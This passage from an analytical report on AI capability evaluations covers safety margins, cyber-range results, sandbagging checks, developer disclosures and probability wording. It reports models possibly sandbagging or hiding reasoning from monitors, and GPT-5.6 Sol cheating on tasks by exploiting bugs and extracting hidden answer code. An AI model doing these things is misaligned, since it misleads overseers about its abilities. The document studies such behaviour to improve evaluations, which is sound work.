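
In an early example protocol from METR, the developer builds in a margin by adjusting the model's measured score for planned increases in compute or for months of further elicitation, then comparing the adjusted score with the threshold. METR added a deliberately cautious rule of thumb. If the measured horizon was below one hour, it thought that even a further fourfold increase in scale was unlikely to create more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. By November 2025, METR was willing to accept a horizon of 20 hours for the dangers it had studied. The later figure is based on much more experience of what agents with a given horizon do in practice, so better knowledge of the danger can make up for a smaller margin.

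Developers have mostly handled the problem by retesting. OpenAI acknowledged in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* that one round of elicitation is likely to give only a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. Anthropic's May 2025 policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version instead uses early warning tests, with an alert threshold meant to flag that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round.

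An alert threshold is the better design in principle, because it ties the margin to the time between tests. A fixed interval doesn't adjust when progress speeds up. Over six months, horizons grow 1.8-fold if they double every seven months, but 3.2-fold if they double every 3.6 months. If progress speeds up, a developer therefore needs either a larger margin or a shorter interval.

Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They assessed twelve companies on risk tolerances and thresholds, and the median score was 17 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored only 39 percent.

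### Eight months of cyber ranges

The British institute's simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, show how fast a negative finding can expire. Before April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company. Then these results followed:

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
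| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April result was partly foreseeable. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, had averaged 16 of the attack's 32 steps, though it had never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and its scores were still rising when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

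In May, a negative finding was overturned without the release of a new model. AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, and it noted that such versions can shift its estimates of what the best models can do. The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower three times, which permanently overturned the finding that no model had solved it.

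The Zero Energy cyber test has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, and AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports twelve successes in twelve runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent lower bound on the success rate is 78 percent. AISI (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public products. The network also had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start.

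The finding that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy with the institute's set-up is still true, even though a later model has succeeded. Broader claims based on failures like this, such as "AI models cannot break into a well-secured network", are no longer true. A claim about a named version can go out of date only through better elicitation, but a claim about AI models in general can go out of date as soon as a developer finishes training a new one, so it needs a much larger margin or an expiry date only weeks away.

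### Why open weights need a larger margin

In its example protocol, METR asks developers considering publishing a model's weights to allow for fine-tuning that other people might do. This enlarges the part of the margin that covers later techniques. Outsiders outnumber any evaluation team, and many of them can afford fine-tuning if it costs less than 1 percent of the original training, as Davidson and colleagues found.

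The margin also has to last longer for published weights, because the developer can't restrict them later. It has to cover the whole time that people might use them, while a hosted model's margin only has to last until the next test. Suppose, as an invented example, that new techniques double a model's horizon once a year. A hosted model that the developer retests every six months needs a factor of 1.4 to cover this improvement, but an open model that people use for three years needs a factor of eight. The open model would need the larger factor at any steady rate of improvement.

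An old open model may well add less harm every year, because attackers will have something better. But this doesn't change what the model can do, so a developer that relies on this argument should compare the model with what attackers could already get elsewhere, rather than claim that it "cannot" help them.

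## How should a report treat assumptions it could not check?

A safety margin starts from a test result, so it gives no protection if that result was misleading. METR's six-month bound on OpenAI's models, for example, started from a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That was a sound starting point only if the model performed as well as it could, if OpenAI had told METR about anything that would have changed the result, and if the tasks were hard enough for a more capable model to score higher. METR could not confirm any of these conditions from the score alone.

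### Was the model trying?

Evaluators can usually see a refusal and discard it. But a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, gives a wrong answer or writes a broken program, much like a model that lacks the ability, so evaluators can't rule out sandbagging from behaviour alone.

METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise a METR test. METR had no great way to rule out sandbagging, and wasn't sure it would find direct evidence even if the model was sandbagging. So it looked for indirect evidence, starting with the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. An AI monitor searched 51 transcripts for signs of sandbagging and flagged seven, but people who read those seven found that all were false alarms. METR's staff read another 30 transcripts and found no signs of sandbagging.

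This is fairly weak evidence. Only 31 of the 81 transcripts came from capability tests, and 11 of those were from an earlier version of the model. The monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it catches real cases equally often and the runs are independent, finding none in 31 runs means that up to about 12 percent of runs could still contain reasoning about sandbagging, at 95 percent confidence. The search can also find sandbagging only if it appears in the written reasoning. In assuming that it would, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statement that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

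Omissions from a model's reasoning are hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another group with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it knew it was being tested. It may have recognized tests less often, or it may have recognized them without writing that down.

Comparing a result with a trend depends less on what the model writes. METR had measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and the 2 hours 42 minutes it measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about what past growth predicted. Other benchmark scores also pointed to a modest improvement. If sandbagging had hidden a much greater ability, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been far ahead of the trend, which came from earlier models that it could not influence. But this argument is weaker when progress is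 speeding up, and it cannot rule out a moderate shortfall. If the true horizon had been 5 hours, a measurement of 2 hours 42 minutes would have looked just as normal.

METR also argued that the model was too unreliable on long tasks to mislead evaluators without leaving traces. This argument would have been circular if it relied only on the model's own scores as evidence of unreliability, so METR relied largely on projections from earlier models. It concluded that sandbagging was unlikely, but called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like.

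### Did the developer share what mattered?

Outside evaluators often get a few days or weeks with a model and know little about how the developer trained it. For its GPT-5 evaluation, METR therefore introduced an "assurance checklist", a set of questions for the developer. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of the answers beside the assumptions they supported:

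| METR's assumption | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide information or make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not far better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | The measured capabilities fitted the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to expect the reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR would assume |
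| METR's results were consistent with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight |
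| The assumptions behind METR's 20-hour projection were reasonable | Confidential information |

METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true. Readers can't see what OpenAI said in the last row, and the exact wording matters in every row. For example, OpenAI could truthfully say it had shared every technique "known to drastically improve performance" while withholding one that raised scores by a fifth, or while missing one that nobody had tried.

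The same evaluation shows how much an evaluator depends on the developer. On 11 November 2025, METR learned that the version it had been testing was final. A day later it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR collected its main results after that notice. If nobody had told METR about the bug, it could easily have published figures for a faulty version of the model.

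OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to review and approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

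A company's right to block publication does little to weaken a reassuring report that the evaluator wrote freely. It matters more when no alarming report appears, because the company might have blocked one. A right to edit can affect the content of a reassuring report. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, and METR then signed off on the final text. Readers need to know whether the company had either right and whether it used it.

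They also need to know how much of the evidence came from the company. The Mythos 5.1 assessment relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

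In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. This access lets METR check things it would otherwise have to take on trust, but readers often still can't check them. In its assessment of AI research at Anthropic that November, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used that right, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's assurances, which is an improvement if they consider METR more neutral.

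### Could the test have registered a higher score?

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so a better model could hardly score higher. A high score on a saturated test still gives a lower bound on ability, but not an upper bound.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked this by constructing an imaginary "composite" agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that looked faulty. These figures are too high for any real agent, because the composite takes the luckiest result on every task and may include some cheating. But they suggest that the suite could register scores well above 2 hours 42 minutes. METR also gave the model two tasks that METR thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. All five attempts at each task failed, including some by an early version of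 the model.

By May 2026, most of that room was gone, which is why METR warned about measurements above 16 hours. When METR introduced the 2026 suite, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. No task was longer than 30 hours.

When a model's time horizon is near the top of the task suite, a few tasks and the shape of the fitted curve can change the estimate a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but METR found that this fell to about 7 hours without the publicly available tasks, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this was strictly better performance. The fitted curve no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks, so it became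 steeper and crossed 50 percent success at a shorter task length.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when tests thin out at higher levels of ability. They place dangers on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity at each level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If a model has passed a threshold, the chance that the tests miss this is:

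P(miss) = exp(−*A*)

Here *A* is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. Suppose the threshold is at level 5 and the model has reached level 10. With a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, *A* is 2.5 and the chance of missing the crossing is 8 percent. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, *A* is 0.9 and the chance is 41 percent. If the threshold is also raised to level 8, where the tests are weak, *A* is 0.2 and the chance is 82 percent.

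These numbers are illustrative and the model ignores false positives, but it shows why several similar scores in a row may not mean that progress has stopped. Once the tests become insensitive, the estimate barely rises even as AI models keep improving. Bova and colleagues recommend spreading effort between tests near the current estimated level and tests of more severe dangers.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capability. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model with these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on the trend, weaknesses it had seen in the model's work, and a small amount of information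 from Anthropic. METR was right to report separately that the test had set no bound, because readers might otherwise have thought that the 38 tasks alone supported this conclusion.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models have plenty of room to improve on that test, but its scores depend on the staff's judgement, which adds another assumption to disclose.

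### Why METR gave three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR (2026) scored the cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

A run like that doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Each way of scoring it requires a different assumption:

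| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What it assumes about the cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs show how it would have done |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model would have succeeded honestly |

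Counting cheating as success instead of failure raised the estimate by about 40 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and at least 24-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol. Saturation probably explains much of the difference. The suite has few long tasks, so the result depends heavily on how evaluators score each one, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of them. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust, but if it had published only the standard one, readers could not have known how much the estimate depended on the scoring rule.

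Rerunning those tasks with the loopholes closed might have resolved the question, but more runs of the same kind would not have. Clearer instructions might have resolved it too, since METR thinks that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat.

METR still believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This conclusion depends much more on OpenAI's scores being accurate and the trend holding than on METR's own measurement.

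OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that Sol does not reach even the High threshold for self-improvement. METR's statement does not support that claim, but a reader who sees the two together could easily assume that it does.

METR found the model's cheating somewhat reassuring. The model had misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had detected and reported incidents, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice more worrying behaviour. METR may become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. So evaluators would need to explain a clean record before treating it as evidence that a model was trying.

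### Listing the premises

A report can set out each premise with who vouches for it and what happens to the conclusion if it is false. For METR's bound on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successors, the list might look like this:

| Premise | Who vouches for it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model was trying | METR, from transcripts and trends, with help from OpenAI's statements about training | The measured horizon is only a lower bound, and the projection starts too low |
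| METR knew of every technique that drastically improves performance | OpenAI | The model can do more than METR saw, and METR needs to rerun the test |
| The tasks left room for a higher score | METR, from its composite agent | The measured horizon may reflect the limit of the test |
| Detected cheating should count as failure | METR, after reviewing the runs | The horizon rises to about 3 hours 50 minutes, which METR said would not change its conclusion |
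| Progress stays on trend for six months | METR, partly from confidential information | The claim about future models fails, but the measurement of this one stands |

The last column shows which premises most need checking. If METR were wrong about cheating here, it would matter little, but for GPT-5.6 Sol, whether there was a usable measurement at all depended on the same premise. An evaluator who can't work out what would follow if a premise were false should write that down too.

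A conclusion can be doubtful even when each of its premises is probably true. An evaluator who is 90 percent sure of each of three independent premises can be only 73 percent sure that all three are true. If one is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument for it fails. Premises that rest on the same company's word are not independent, so one mistaken or misleading answer could undermine several of them.

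A report should state its most important unchecked assumptions in the same sentence as its conclusion, so that a reader who quotes the sentence quotes the assumptions too. An example is "The model's time horizon is below 6 hours, assuming it was not sandbagging and OpenAI's answers were accurate."

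## Which words should carry the probability?

An evaluator who has stated her assumptions still has to say how probable her conclusion is. Writers usually use a word such as "unlikely", which two readers can take to mean very different probabilities. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have worked on this problem for decades, and their experience suggests that she should print a number or a range beside whichever word she chooses.

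### A "serious possibility" in 1951

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote that an invasion of Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members and found that, although they had all agreed to the wording, the odds they had in mind ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

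Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, worked out a scale to prevent this:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They had started with eleven phrases, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them anyway. They left "possible" off the scale and reserved it, without any modifier, for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds the writer could not estimate. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because "serious" suggests odds without giving any.

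Kent never got his colleagues to adopt a fixed vocabulary. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about most other expressions.

### Three scales in use

American intelligence agencies must now use the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Directive 203, from ODNI, the office that oversees them. British agencies use the "probability yardstick" in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a scale set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

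| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
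| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The IPCC's bands overlap, so an event with a probability of 0.5 percent counts as "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps, so no term covers an estimate of 7 percent.

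"Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent on the US intelligence community's scale and 0 to 10 percent on the IPCC's, so a reader who assumes the wrong scale can take the probability to be lower or higher than the evaluator meant. For example, if she uses the intelligence scale and means 15 percent, a climate scientist will think she means 10 percent at most.

Either scale may be too coarse for catastrophic risks. According to a British government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the national security risk assessment generally covers risks with at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. The yardstick uses "remote chance" for both that probability and 1 in 20, which is 5,000 times as high. For an event that would kill a million people, those probabilities imply 10 and 50,000 expected deaths. The IPCC's lowest band has the same problem to a lesser degree.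 The American scale starts at 1 percent, so it has no term for the 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe in METR's early rule of thumb.

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to quantify very improbable outcomes where they can, because these outcomes matter when the harm would be large or irreversible. An evaluator with enough evidence could write "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000." Tests alone will seldom provide that evidence, since ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts with no harmful result. If she lacks it, she can write "below 1 percent" and add that her evidence doesn't support a narrower range.

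According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the British government uses the yardstick to score the likelihood of malicious risks such as cyber attacks, which AI evaluators also worry about. The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tell intelligence analysts to use it too, and to explain any other probability wording. An official who uses the yardstick may therefore read "highly unlikely" in an AI evaluation as 10 to 20 percent, even if the evaluator meant something else.

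### The probability of what?

AI evaluations have a further ambiguity that no scale removes. "The model is very unlikely to break into the network" could describe its success rate on a single attempt, or the evaluator's doubt that it has the ability at all. The first can be true when the second is unwarranted. A model with a 2 percent success rate is very unlikely to succeed on any one attempt, by the IPCC's definition, but over 100 independent attempts it has an 87 percent chance of at least one success, which is "very likely" on the American scale. Evaluators therefore have to state whether the probability is for one attempt, for a user with a stated budget, or for the claim that the model has the ability.

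"Could" causes similar trouble. Kent noted that analysts used it for both "might" and "has the capability to". "The model could break into a company network" may mean that the model has this ability or that it might have it. "The model could not reach the payroll file" may mean that the model did not reach the file in the test or that it lacks the ability to, so "did not reach" is clearer for reporting the test result.

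### Likelihood and confidence

All three institutions separate how likely something is from how good the grounds are for saying so. For example, someone might give a fair coin and a coin she suspects is bent each an even chance of landing heads, but have high confidence in the first estimate and low confidence in the second.

The difference shows when new evidence arrives. Suppose two evaluators both put the chance that a model succeeds on its next attempt at 10 percent, but one has evidence equivalent to ten past attempts and the other has evidence equivalent to a hundred. If the next attempt succeeds, a standard Bayesian update raises the first evaluator's estimate to 18 percent and the second's to only 11 percent. A reader who sees only the original 10 percent figures can't tell which estimate new evidence would change more.

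British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Volatility would lower confidence in almost any claim about next year's AI models. The analysts also state what uncertainty remains and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

To avoid confusion, the American directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." The original 2007 directive did not define the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University reports that agencies have used them inconsistently as a result.

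The IPCC's method is the most explicit. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and grade agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two grades to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two grades. The confidence levels are not probabilities, so "high confidence" does not mean 80 or 90 percent.

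When an IPCC report gives a probability without a confidence level, readers are supposed to assume that confidence is high or very high. AI evaluators should not copy this convention, because few of their readers would know it.

### Applying both to the break-in test

Suppose three professional penetration testers spend two months trying to get the model to break into five simulated company networks and fail. Before the test, the evaluator thought there was a 50 percent chance that a computer science graduate with $10,000 and a month could get the model to do it. The same test brought out the ability in nine of ten positive controls, so she estimates that it has a 90 percent chance of detecting the ability. Bayes' rule then gives a 9 percent probability that the graduate could succeed, which is "very unlikely" on both the American scale and the IPCC's.

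Ten controls are not many, though, and the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 55 percent. In that case the answer is 31 percent, which is merely "unlikely" on either scale. She might grade her evidence as medium, because the testers were skilled but one person designed all five networks. If a second team with a different scaffold also failed but got much further, she might grade agreement as medium too. She could then write:

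> We estimate a 9 percent chance that a computer science graduate with $10,000 and a month could use this model to break into a network like these, and the figure could plausibly be as high as 30 percent. Our confidence is moderate, because we had only ten positive controls and one person designed all the networks.

The estimate also depends on her starting odds, so she should state those too.

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to assess separately any finding that is conditional on another, which is useful for assumptions that evaluators can't check. Suppose the 9 percent assumes that the model was trying. If the evaluator still sees a 5 percent chance that it was sandbagging, and thinks that a sandbagging model would have the ability nine times in ten, her overall figure is:

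0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × 90% = 13%

Publishing both figures shows how much the assumption matters.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each team member write down an estimate before the group discussion, since groups tend to converge and become overconfident. If Kent's board had done this, it would have discovered its disagreement about Yugoslavia before publication.

### How people read the words

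Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, participants gave their best guess at the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. Some participants saw only the words, while others could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions.

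"Very unlikely" should have meant less than 10 percent. Only 4.6 percent of people without the table and 7.5 percent of people with it gave a range entirely within that band. About half of each group gave a range entirely outside it. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained an awkward double negative, but the researchers found no systematic differences in responses to sentences that used the same term.

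*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) reported similar results from a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 valid responses across 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as over 90 percent, to mean around 70 percent, according to Fordham University. Printing the range beside the word helped. For "very unlikely", it raised the share of estimates within the IPCC's range from about 16 percent to only about 32 percent, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016).

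The American scale does better, perhaps because its bands do not overlap. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports. They randomly assigned each person to one of four formats:

| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap between their range and the official one | Best guesses inside the official range |
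|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By opening a linked table | 39% | 64% |
| By hovering over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with the linked table opened it, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. A glossary at the back of a system card would probably help as little.

Budescu's other remedy is to redefine the terms to match ordinary usage. When researchers derived new bands from the way Americans use the words, about 40 percent of British and Australian interpretations fell within them, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's bands. But the public's "very unlikely" covers a wider range than the IPCC's, so this change would make the scale even coarser at the bottom, where catastrophic risks belong.

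### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can suggest the same probability but lead readers to think about different things. Kent noted in a footnote that a 30 percent chance of something important being true is highly significant, but that an analyst who calls it "improbable" will probably sound much more negative than she intends.

Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues tested the effect in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, a set of eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 people in Britain read either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". On average, they took the first to mean 24 percent and the second 19 percent. They then completed a sentence about a possible flood by choosing a reason. Of those who read that a flood was unlikely, 97 percent chose a reason why it would not happen, such as the area being far from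 the river, compared with 20 percent of those who read "a small possibility".

In another of the experiments, 802 people read one of four versions of a forecast about global warming reaching 3°C:

| Wording | Readers who focused on the event happening | Scientists out of 100 they thought would agree |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 34% | 42 |
| It is likely that it will not | 39% | 40 |
| There is a small probability | 75% | 59 |
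| There is a 10–33% probability | 79% | 62 |

The number had much the same effect as "a small probability". It also made the forecast seem better supported, which helps an evaluator who worries that "unlikely" will sound like one side of a dispute. The wording did not affect how concerned these readers were about climate change, although it did in a later experiment.

Wording can also change what people do. An earlier study, *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020), had 55 people play a game in which they decided whether to evacuate an area that might have a landslide. A correct evacuation earned 20 points, a needless one lost 5, and staying put during a landslide lost 50, so evacuating was the better choice whenever the probability of a landslide was above about 7 percent. When forecasts used the IPCC's terms, such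 as "unlikely", players failed to evacuate before a landslide in 11 percent of decisions and evacuated needlessly in 17 percent. With terms such as "a small probability", the figures were 6 percent and 31 percent. Players made more mistakes with the second set of terms but scored more points, because a needless evacuation lost fewer points than a failure to evacuate.

Missing a dangerous ability in an AI model is likewise often worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard. This is a reason to write "a 9 percent chance that the graduate could break in" rather than "it is unlikely that she could". But an evaluator who picks a phrase for its effect on decisions is partly making the decision herself. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both sides of a probability to avoid this, so the evaluator could add that there is a 91 percent chance that the graduate could not break in. "Unlikely" is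 still reasonable when the evaluator means that readers can set the possibility aside.

These experiments were about floods, landslides and climate change, so the size of the effect for AI is uncertain. The direction is probably the same, since the effect comes from ordinary English and appeared even when the subject was a school test.

### Phrases that state no probability

"We cannot rule out that the model has this ability" means little more than Kent's "possible". It gives no odds, and it doesn't state how low the probability must be before the evaluator would rule the ability out. Suppose two evaluators both estimate a 1 percent chance that a model can break into a network. One considers an ability ruled out below 5 percent, and the other only below 0.1 percent. The first will write that she has ruled it out and the second that she cannot, so they will seem to disagree even though their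 estimates are the same.

The phrase can still be used to trigger action. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, without waiting for proof that it had. A developer that uses such a rule should say how improbable an ability must be to count as ruled out. Kent, too, thought a bare "possible" was useful for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, because it would prompt readers to plan for them. He warned that the word would lose this effect if analysts also used it for trivial matters.

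"There is no evidence that the model can do this" is true if evaluators ran an excellent test and the model failed, but also if the test was too weak to detect the ability or nobody tested the model. In all three cases, a casual reader could take the phrase as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

"We did not find" is better because readers at least learn that someone looked. It works well as a test result if the writer adds what the search involved, for example "in fifty attempts with a command line and a two-hour limit". The probability that the model has the ability still needs its own sentence.

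If the evaluator has no basis for an estimate, she can use the IPCC's grades and write that evidence is limited and agreement is low. She should not write "about as likely as not", which the IPCC's guidance forbids using to express ignorance.

### The case against fixed scales

Kent called his opponents "poets". One of them argued that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. The poets also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the analyst chose her words. The experiments largely support the second point, but they also show that readers understand more of the intended meaning when the sentence includes a number.

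The UK Government prefers words because numbers can make a judgement look overly precise when it does not come from quantitative data. This is a fair objection to "9 percent" on its own, but a weaker one to "9 percent, and plausibly as high as 30", which shows the imprecision more openly than "very unlikely" does. Budescu would keep the standard terms but let authors print a narrower range whenever their evidence supports one.

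Intelligence agencies have also tried numbers. According to the CIA, America's Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its major product lines in 1976. Wintle and colleagues describe a longer trial, from 2004 to 2011, in which a Canadian intelligence unit printed figures such as "1/10" after its probability words. Its analysts resisted at first, partly because they feared that readers would think the figures had been calculated scientifically. The analysts later got used to the figures, and the trial's organiser reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements. This is evidence that numbers are workable, but not that they made the forecasts more accurate.

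Another objection is that context changes how people read a word, however it is defined. Even weather forecasters, who are trained to tie particular phrases to particular numbers, translate them differently in different contexts. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that readers may also adjust their interpretation according to how serious the consequences seem. In reports on dangerous AI abilities, the consequences are nearly always serious, so evaluators have more reason than most writers not to rely on words alone.

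Numerical probabilities also let outsiders check an evaluator's record, which they can't do with reports of "no evidence". If an institute publishes 40 negative findings and gives each a 5 to 20 percent chance of being wrong, about two to eight of them should be wrong. If better elicitation later overturns fifteen, the institute was overconfident. If it overturns only one, the institute may have been too cautious, but this evidence is weaker because some errors may not have been found.

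## How do clinical trials and other sciences report null results?

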